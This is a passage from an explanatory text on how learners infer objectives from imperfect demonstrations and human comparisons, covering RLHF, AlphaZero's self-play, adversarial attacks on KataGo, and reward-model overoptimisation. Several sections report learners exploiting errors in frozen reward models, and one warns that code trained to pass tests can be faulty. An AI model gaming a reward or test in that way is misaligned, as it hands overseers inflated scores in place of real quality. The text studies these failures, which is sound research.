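When several people supply the recordings, the learner can use differences in their skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every teacher mixes the same good policy with the same poor one, in unknown proportions. Suppose one driver follows the good policy 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and both have recorded equal amounts of driving. A move that only the good policy makes then comes from the first driver nine times out of ten. A classifier that learns to tell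 which driver made each move therefore also learns something about which moves are good.

The program starts with random guesses at each teacher's skill and uses them to train a model that scores every move. It then re-estimates each teacher's skill as the share of their moves that the model rates more likely good than bad, and repeats the two steps. If the estimates end up nearly identical, it starts again with new guesses.

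The recordings alone cannot show which of the two policies is the good one. Swapping them explains the recordings equally well, much like the mirror image Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Pan and colleagues asked an expert to check five moves, and found that checking one worked about as well. So little advice is enough only because their model allows just two policies. The learner then practises with the scores as its reward, while the program keeps revising the scoring model.

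The tests used four simulated robots, each with six artificial teachers made by mixing data from a fully trained program and a poorly trained one. The fully trained program supplied half of the data in one test and a tenth in the other.

| Robot | Demonstrations, half good | Learner | Demonstrations, one-tenth good | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,016 | 6,085 | 1,816 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,989 | 8,751 | 5,222 | 7,335 |
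| Swimmer | 191 | 305 | 71 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 3,097 | 3,959 | 1,063 | 2,962 |

The learner beat the average demonstration in seven of the eight cases, and beat every rival method that had to use the same mixed data. It probably did not match its best teacher. The averages for the two mixtures imply that the good program alone earned about 6,800 on Ant and 15,900 on HalfCheetah. The method is designed to recover the good policy, so it does not show the learner how to do better. The six teachers here also shared a single poor policy, whereas real teachers make different kinds of mistakes.

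Pan and colleagues also describe a related method, PAIL. It learns a reward from people's comparisons, uses that reward to weight each demonstration, and adds the learner's own best runs to the data.

### Comparing clips while the learner practises

With T-REX, the teacher finishes before the learner begins to practise, so nobody checks the new behaviour that the reward model encourages. Christiano and colleagues instead had people judge new behaviour as the learner produced it, with three processes running at the same time.

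1. The learner practises and adjusts its policy to increase its estimated reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the practice runs. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The program trains the reward model on all the comparisons so far, and the learner continues with the new estimates.

The researchers changed the Bradley–Terry model slightly by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. They also trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most, although this made the results worse in some tasks.

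People gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the learner to nearly match a program that received the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, generated automatically from the true reward, it did slightly better than that program. The researchers suggest this was because the reward model gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to a reward later, which makes the task easier to learn. With 5,500 human comparisons, the learner improved in most of the seven Atari games but often fell short of a program that received the score. The comparisons took a few hours, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

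After testing how well comparisons can replace a known reward, the researchers tried behaviours for which no reward existed. They taught the Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, to do repeated backflips and land upright. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Nobody had demonstrated a backflip with the robot or written a formula for one. The result has no score, because the researchers judged it by watching, and they had also supplied the comparisons. But the case shows that a learner can acquire a skill that its teachers can recognise but cannot perform.

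People needed to keep judging the learner's behaviour as it practised. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. With continuing feedback, a person can see such behaviour and rank it lower.

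### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons can only help with behaviour that the learner produces, and a beginner at Montezuma's Revenge may wander for hours without doing anything worth preferring. Comparisons are also slow. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person conveys only a few hundred bits per hour this way. For both reasons, they first trained the learner to imitate the expert tester's demonstrations, which gave it a reasonable starting policy. They then used comparisons to train a reward model while the learner practised. In some runs, the program also created extra comparisons automatically by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than a clip of the learner's early play.

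Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of nine Atari games, even with about 1,000 comparisons. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress. In most of these experiments, a program that had access to the true score made the comparisons.

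A learner that outperforms imitation may still do worse than its teacher. Ibarz and colleagues claim to have clearly exceeded human performance in two games, Pong and Enduro, though the expert was relatively poor at Enduro. According to figures that Brown and colleagues collected, the learner averaged 500 points in Seaquest, while the expert's best game scored 101,120.

Ibarz and colleagues also trained new learners on frozen reward models from successful runs. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new learners exploited errors in the frozen models, so the estimated reward rose while the true score collapsed. They saw this persist only when the feedback had stopped.

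### Summaries that readers preferred

Comparisons suit language models because nobody has a formula for good writing. Engineers had usually trained summarising programs to imitate human-written summaries, and scored them by their overlap with those summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues argued that both were only rough substitutes for quality, and trained on people's preferences instead. They used posts from Reddit, where users often add a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

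*A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) describes the procedure. Several models summarised each post, and a person chose the better of two summaries. The researchers trained a reward model to give each summary a single score, based on the post and the summary, with the preferred summary scoring higher. They then used reinforcement learning to train the summarising model to raise that score, with a penalty for moving too far from the initial model.

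Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.45 points in the Bradley–Terry model. On news articles, the summaries were nearly as good as the references.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, where the study appeared as *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), remarked that reference summaries such as TL;DRs are usually noisy. Someone who adds a hurried line to a Reddit post is not trying to write the best possible summary, so a model can improve on that line without writing better than a careful person. Models did less well in a later comparison, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). Evaluators preferred summaries by InstructGPT, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had trained partly on comparisons, to human-written ones only 35% of the time. The study's best method, which learned from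 written criticism as well as examples, roughly matched people at 51%.

The 2020 result is still evidence that comparisons can take a model past the examples it first learned to imitate. But it measures success by judges' preferences, so an error that judges tend to miss would not count against the model in training or in the test.

### When judging is easier than doing

People can recognise a good result without being able to produce one, so they can teach a skill beyond their own by judging performances. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports a direct test of this, the Deep TAMER experiment, in which people trained a program by approving or disapproving of its actions as they watched. The same people then tried the task themselves and did worse than the program.

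The form of the judgement also matters. People tend to praise the same action less as a learner improves, so treating praise as a fixed reward can mislead a program. Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when comparing two clips than when scoring each one.

Human comparisons become unreliable when people can't see what matters. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for using too much joint force from the standard rewards for simulated robots, because nobody can see that force in a video. In Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, a learner trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Longer clips show more context but take longer to judge.

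Judges may also have to guess what will happen after a clip ends. Judges in Ibarz and colleagues' study tended to prefer clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They may have meant to encourage exploration, but the reward model assigned high reward to particular spots, and the learner got stuck there, repeating useless movements. In Montezuma's Revenge, judges also marked the player down for dying, although the game's score does not penalize it. This preference was reasonable, but it gave the learner a different objective from the one the researchers measured.

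The lane by the school could cause both kinds of error. A two-second clip might show the van driving quickly along an empty street, with the school just out of view. A judge unfamiliar with the area would approve of the short cut, and the reward model would record a preference the driver does not have.

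## AlphaZero and chess: learning with the objective given

The rules of chess determine who won a game, so a chess program does not have to infer its objective from people. The London company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017 and gave it the rules and a score for each result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero therefore tests only whether an optimiser can surpass human skill once it has an exact objective.

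### How DeepMind dropped the human games

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, did have human teachers. It played Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to compete for territory. DeepMind first trained a network to predict expert players' moves, which is behavioural cloning, and then improved it by reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner of games that the first network played against itself. AlphaGo used both networks to guide a search through possible continuations. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

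*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random moves and improved only by playing against itself, a method called *self-play*. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games and ran a tournament between the programs. On their rating scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

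| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | At the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero won their match by 89 games to 11. The human games may have held Master back, but the match cannot isolate their effect because Master also kept some hand-designed components from the older programs.

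In another experiment, the researchers trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict moves in amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. When tested on professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network of the same size and 51.3% for the larger one. Yet the self-play program beat the program with the human-trained network within 24 hours of starting to learn.

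(The paper contradicts itself on a related point. The main text credits the human-trained network with better predictions of who would win professional games, but a table at the end gives it the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177. The figures for moves do not have this problem.)

Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who wrote a commentary on the result, took it to suggest that programs based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise", according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). The experiment with the KGS games supports a narrower conclusion, because its human-trained network copied amateurs and never practised afterwards, so it had little chance to exceed them by much. Master also started by copying people, but it then practised and became far stronger than any human player. Learning from human games therefore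 does not prevent superhuman play if the program can go on to optimise an exact score.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. For each game, DeepMind trained a separate network, which takes in a position s and gives out two estimates:

(p, v) = f(s)

The list p contains a probability for each move, and v is the expected result, between −1 and 1. For example, v would be 0.5 for a position that the player wins half the time and otherwise draws. The network could play on its own by choosing the move with the highest probability, but AlphaZero uses it to guide a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores a growing tree of possible continuations.

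1. From the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each step until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates the new position and gives a probability for each move there.
3. The program passes this value back along the path and updates the average value and visit count of every move on it.
4. After many such simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training it often picks at random instead, in proportion to the visits, so that the games vary.

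The search needs a rule for deciding which move is most promising in step 1. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives the rule in full. The program picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value the search has found after the move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of visits so far. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term favours moves that the network rates as likely and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so in a long search the average value matters most.

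Suppose a position has two moves, and the network gives a quiet move a probability of 90% and a sacrifice 10%. Every position after the quiet move is worth 0, and every position after the sacrifice is worth 0.5. With c = 1, the search first runs about nine simulations on the quiet move, until the second term is larger for the sacrifice. It then tries the sacrifice and finds the higher value. After 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used for each move in training, 1,529 have gone to the sacrifice, or about 96%. The network initially favored the worse move, but the search corrected this by evaluating the positions that each move leads to.

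The correction depends on the network's value estimates being roughly right. If the network had also undervalued the positions after the sacrifice, the search would have had to look further ahead to find the benefit, and might have missed it.

### Why self-play improves the network

During training, AlphaZero plays both sides of each game and searches before every move. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the final result for the player to move, z. The network then learns to match both by reducing the loss

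loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in predicting the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.5 and the player went on to lose, this term is (−1 − 0.5)², or 2.25. The second term penalises a mismatch between the network's move probabilities and the search's. For the two moves above, it is 2.21 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.18 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large, and λ sets the weight of this term.

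After training on these examples, the network would rate the sacrifice highly without any search. The next search would start from this better guess and could use its simulations to look further ahead. Repeating the cycle makes the search stronger, which produces better examples for training a stronger network.

This process depends on game results. In the last few moves of a game, the search can reach checkmate, where the rules give an exact score. The network learns to value the positions just before checkmate, and searches from earlier positions can then use those values. A program trained only on its own evaluations could become more consistent without playing any better.

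DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "its own teacher", and its training closely resembles ordinary imitation. As in DAgger, the network learns to copy its teacher's moves in positions reached by its own play. But DAgger's teacher is fixed, while AlphaZero's is the network combined with search, which finds better moves than the network alone and improves whenever the network does. The objective still comes from the rules of the game.

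Self-play also needs variety, or the program would keep playing the same games. AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that it might try any legal move. It also generated games only with its best network so far, and replaced that network when a new one won more than 55% of their test games. AlphaZero dropped this contest and always used the latest network.

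AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours and played 44 million games, or more than 1,300 a second. Playing that fast required 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, and another 16 trained the network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours. Repeated training runs reached similar strength.

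### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind announced AlphaZero with a 100-game match against Stockfish, reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them with the white pieces, drew 72 and lost none. In 1,200 further games that started from twelve popular human openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

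Chess players and programmers questioned the match conditions. *AlphaZero Chess*, by Doggers, includes a long comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad objected that both programs had a fixed minute for each move, although Stockfish's programmers had put much work into its method for allocating time across moves. He also complained that the version of Stockfish was a year old, ran more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for storing positions. He expected many more draws under normal conditions.

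The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had used a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. The complaint was fair about the training, but not about the match, where AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs. Romstad made the point about training more precisely when he called the four-hour figure "highly misleading". The training used 5,000 chips, so four hours amounted to more than two years of work for one chip.

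DeepMind answered most of the complaints a year later with a longer match. The chess news site chess24 judged the new conditions much more rigorous.

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's set-up | 64 threads, 1 GB of memory for positions | 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship |
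| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games. By the usual rating formula, AlphaZero's lead shrank from about 100 points to about 50, although a high share of draws makes any lead look smaller. Other matches confirmed that the lead was real. AlphaZero beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings, and it beat the standard version with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

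AlphaZero and Stockfish could not run on equal hardware, because AlphaZero ran on TPUs and Stockfish cannot use them. In DeepMind's *AlphaZero* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) compare a TPU to a high-end graphics card in speed but caution that the two are not directly comparable. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero did not win by examining more positions.

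No person played in any of these matches, so the claim that AlphaZero is superhuman rests on its having beaten Stockfish, which was already much stronger than people. Stockfish's superiority over people is hardly in doubt. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for the next two decades. When AlphaZero appeared, the grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave said that he would not even dream of winning one game against Stockfish. The inference that AlphaZero is stronger than people is sound for ordinary chess, though the same kind of inference has since failed in a case from Go.

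AlphaZero has both better judgement and greater speed than people. According to DeepMind, it searches tens of thousands of positions per decision, compared with hundreds for a human grandmaster. AlphaGo Zero's ratings in Go give some indication of how much this search matters. Without search, its network saw only the present position but still played very strong Go, with a rating of 3,055, slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui. Search added more than 2,000 points, raising the rating to 5,185.

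### Human ideas in a program that never saw a human game

Through self-play, AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people know, including the most popular chess openings. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences in Go and later came to prefer new variants. It sometimes learned things in a different order from people. People learn early to read a "ladder", a forced capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in training.

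McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human ideas inside the chess network. They used ordinary chess software to label positions from 100,000 human games with concepts such as whether a player is in check, how mobile the pieces are, and whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to predict the label from the activity of one layer, while leaving the network unchanged. If the probe works well on new positions, that layer contains the information in an accessible form.

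Many concepts were easier to predict from the trained network than from the raw board or from an untrained network. For many of them, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of a million training steps, then improved rapidly. In an earlier version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluations from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the evaluations depended mainly on material, the total worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important much later.

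There were also differences between the network and Stockfish. As AlphaZero got stronger, its network matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first, then less closely. The researchers also examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all twelve of these where the estimate favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. The network's evaluation seems to include the coming capture, which Stockfish's formula for a single position leaves out. These results are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. They show that the network contains the information, but do not prove that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

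AlphaZero was given only the objective of winning, yet it uses many of the same methods as human players. Good players protect the king and avoid losing pieces because this usually helps them win. An apprenticeship learner that inferred its objective from their games might treat a safe king and extra pieces as valuable in themselves, and would then avoid some of AlphaZero's best moves. AlphaZero often gives up material for a long-term advantage, and sometimes leaves its king in the centre when people would move it to safety. These moves are consistent with its objective, which depends only on the result of the game.

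### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had found

If AlphaZero has learned things about chess that people don't know, people might be able to learn them too. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such knowledge and tried to teach it to four grandmasters. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They found each direction by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, and solving for a direction along which the selected line scored higher at every step. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different best moves.

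The researchers then discarded concepts that were hard to teach or already familiar. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for a concept, trained it on example positions, and checked whether it did better on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they compared how well they could rebuild each concept's direction from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and from its activity on human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

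One of the grandmasters was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800. Each first tried to solve a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra positions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
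| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, but the numbers are small. The later positions may have been easier, and no comparison group practised on ordinary positions. The researchers made that comparison only with the artificial student, which examples of a concept helped much more than random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) claim only that the results "suggest" an improvement, where the earlier version had "show".

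The players' comments give a better idea of what they may have learned. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke a pawn advance that weakened Black's king, and then brought the bishop back to the natural square. In some continuations, that small weakness made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", had found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept before the lesson and found two of four afterwards.

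Another concept, accepting a loss of material in return for space, did not transfer. A grandmaster found the right move in one position before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in another position afterwards, because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. They suggest that players trust familiar principles even after learning an exception. The players are the apprentices here, and they have the usual difficulty of working out from a few examples when a teacher's choice applies.

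### What the games made easy

The rules of Go specify exactly what every move does, so AlphaGo Zero could use them as a perfect simulator, both to play millions of games and to look ahead within each one. A delivery company has no such simulator for traffic, and a robot has none for a wet floor or a loose screw. AlphaGo Zero's designers also fitted the network to the shape of the board and built in the fact that rotating a position doesn't change its value. AlphaZero didn't use rotations, because chess and shogi lack that symmetry.

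DeepMind partly removed the need for a simulator with MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero learns a model that predicts the reward, the value of the situation and the best moves. It plans by searching with this model instead of the rules, and it matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi. It also played Atari video games without being given the rules for looking ahead. But MuZero still practised in the real game, which supplied the legal moves and always returned the correct result, so it did not have to learn its objective.

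In a two-player game, self-play also gives the learner an opponent that is always about as strong as it is, so the games are neither hopeless nor trivially easy, and they get harder as it improves. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the method as most directly suited to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole board. A van driver has no such opponent, so an engineer would have to find delivery problems of suitable difficulty some other way.

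An exact objective is still partly a choice. AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning, which was enough for Go. Chess players often draw, so AlphaZero estimated and optimised the expected result. DeepMind used the ordinary chess score, which puts a draw halfway between a win and a loss. A player who needs to win the last round of a tournament would value a draw much less and want a program that took more risks.

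### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Programs given an exact objective and enormous amounts of practice can still have weaknesses. A 2022 study by Lan and colleagues, cited by Schut and colleagues, found that programs like AlphaZero can be vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in a position. In Go, adding one or two stones that made no real difference to the game could make a strong program choose a losing move.

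In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a freely available Go program that learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman, yet amateurs could easily beat the second program.

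The most effective attack gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones, although a person watching can see it coming. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the technique and beat top Go programs without a computer's help.

Claims of superhuman strength usually assume that if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first would also beat the third. That assumption fails here, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Ratings summarise how a program does against its usual opponents, so they do not rule out a strategy that would beat it but that none of those opponents uses. The objective was correct, since KataGo's score recorded every one of these games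 as a loss. KataGo had rarely met such positions in self-play because a player of its own strength had no reason to create them. Behavioural cloning has a similar weakness in situations the teacher never encountered.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which helped against the known attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Conditions for a defence are unusually favourable in Go, which has exact rules, unlimited practice and programs far above human strength. There would be fewer chances to find the weaknesses of a system that learns to drive from a few hundred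 recordings.

### Answers that a program can check

Outside games, a checker can take the place of the rules for some tasks. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or verify a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Researchers can then train a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer that passes. By 2026 this had become a routine part of training leading language models.

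The Chinese company DeepSeek described an early example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers started with a model that had learned to predict text, and gave it mathematics and programming problems without examples of how to reason through them. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of this model, called R1-Zero, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had learned a great deal from human writing before it began practicing. The reward did not measure clarity, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so the engineers brought back some worked examples for the final model.

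AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, comes closer to AlphaZero. It searches for proofs in Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows, and it learns from the ones it finds. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. The translation matters because Lean can check whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the problem the examiners intended.

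Tests for code are less exact than proofs, since a faulty program can pass all of them, and a learner that optimises for passing tests may learn to write such programs. Coding and mathematics also need a supply of problems at the right level. In chess, each improvement in the opponent provides a new problem, whereas a person or another program has to produce the mathematics problems.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue for extending this approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect diminishing returns from imitating human data, because the most useful new insights in fields such as mathematics and science lie beyond what people have written down. They point out that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. In their view, future systems should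 learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods, with rewards based on measurable consequences such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels.

The examples show that much of the earlier problem returns outside games. A heart-rate monitor gives an accurate number, but somebody still has to decide how far to lower the rate and what to give up for it. Silver and Sutton propose that a network could choose and combine such measurements according to a user's goals, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. The measurements would come from the world, but the network would have to learn from the user how much each one matters. AlphaZero was given its objective, so its record is not evidence of how accurate a learned objective would be.

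## How errors in a learned objective limit the gain

Unlike AlphaZero, a learner that estimates its objective from recordings or comparisons works with a reward function that is wrong in places. A short proof shows that if the errors are small everywhere, the learner still beats any teacher who is weak enough.

### A bound from the largest error

If the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most d in any state, the discounted errors over an endless run add up to at most d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ). Every policy's learned return is therefore within d/(1 − γ) of its true return.

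Now suppose that the learner follows the policy with the highest learned return. The truly best policy has a learned return at most d/(1 − γ) below its true return, and the learner's policy has a learned return at least as high as that. The learner's true return may then be another d/(1 − γ) lower. So

learner's true return ≥ best possible true return − 2d/(1 − γ)

With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the learner loses at most 2 points, a small loss if rewards run from 0 to 1, since the highest possible return is then 100. If the teacher falls 5 points short of the best possible return, the learner beats the teacher by at least 3 points. But if the teacher is only 1 point short, the learner could end up as much as 1 point behind.

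The loss can be that large. Suppose one road earns 0.52 a step and another earns 0.50, and the learned reward underrates the better road by 0.01 and overrates the worse one by 0.01. The learned reward is then 0.51 for both. A learner that picks the worse road loses 0.02 on every step, which adds up to 2 with γ = 0.99. A longer horizon increases the loss, and with γ = 0.999 the same error allows a loss of 20.

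The condition that Brown and colleagues prove in their D-REX paper for beating the demonstrations has a similar form:

best possible return − average return of the demonstrations > ε_Φ + 2d/(1 − γ)

They assume that the learned reward, like Abbeel and Ng's, is a weighted sum of features. The new term, ε_Φ, is the largest difference on any feature between the best policy's feature expectations and the learner's. It allows for a learner that has not fully optimised the learned reward. If ε_Φ is 1 in the example above, the demonstrations must fall more than 3 points short instead of more than 2.

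A learner that has fully optimised the learned reward doesn't need the extra term, because it scores at least as high on that reward as the truly best policy. The term can also be large even when the learner does as well as the best policy, since two policies with very different feature totals can have the same return. A simpler bound is that a learner within ρ of the highest learned return loses at most ρ + 2d/(1 − γ).

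### Where the errors are

The weak point of both conditions is d, the largest error in any state, because recordings can't reveal an error in a state that nobody recorded. In the delivery task, the learned reward might be exact everywhere except in the lane by the school, where it leaves out the driver's five-point deduction. Then d is 5, and with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss of 100 points, although the best acceptable trip earns only 4.58. The actual loss is 2.88, still enough to put the learner below its teacher's average.

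In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find that in many realistic cases a designer's reward can differ from the true reward by an arbitrarily large amount in some states. In such cases, a guarantee based on the largest error does not apply.

Optimisation also makes errors matter more than their average size suggests. Suppose a program scores many possible trips, and each score is the trip's true quality plus random noise. The highest-scoring trips tend to be good, but they also tend to have scores that the noise has raised. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, a trip that scores 4 points above the average is only about 2 points better than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the real share of the apparent gain is the variance of the quality divided by the combined variance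 of quality and noise.

With this kind of error, the learner gets half the estimated gain, and searching harder still brings improvement. The true reward falls only if the errors get worse as the learner moves away from the data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and a language model trained on those scores will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Pan and colleagues raise a similar concern about T-REX and D-REX, which optimise a fixed reward function and can take the learner into states that the demonstrations never reached.

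### Optimising past the peak

Gao and colleagues measured how far the true reward rises before it falls. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

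They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. To measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as their probabilities differ more. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If x is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the results:

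best-of-n: true reward = x(α − βx)

reinforcement learning: true reward = x(α − β log x)

The coefficient α controls the early rise and β the later decline. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest true reward, 1.25, when x is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. At x = 5 the gain is back to zero. The estimated reward keeps rising throughout, so a designer who watches only that number sees what looks like steady progress. Researchers call this fall in true reward, while the estimate rises, *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000.

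Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher true rewards and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the process because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. The experiments covered only two language model sizes, so they are weak evidence about much more capable learners.

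The same decline appears in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula from reinforcement learning to these methods, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

### Reward models that learn the wrong cue

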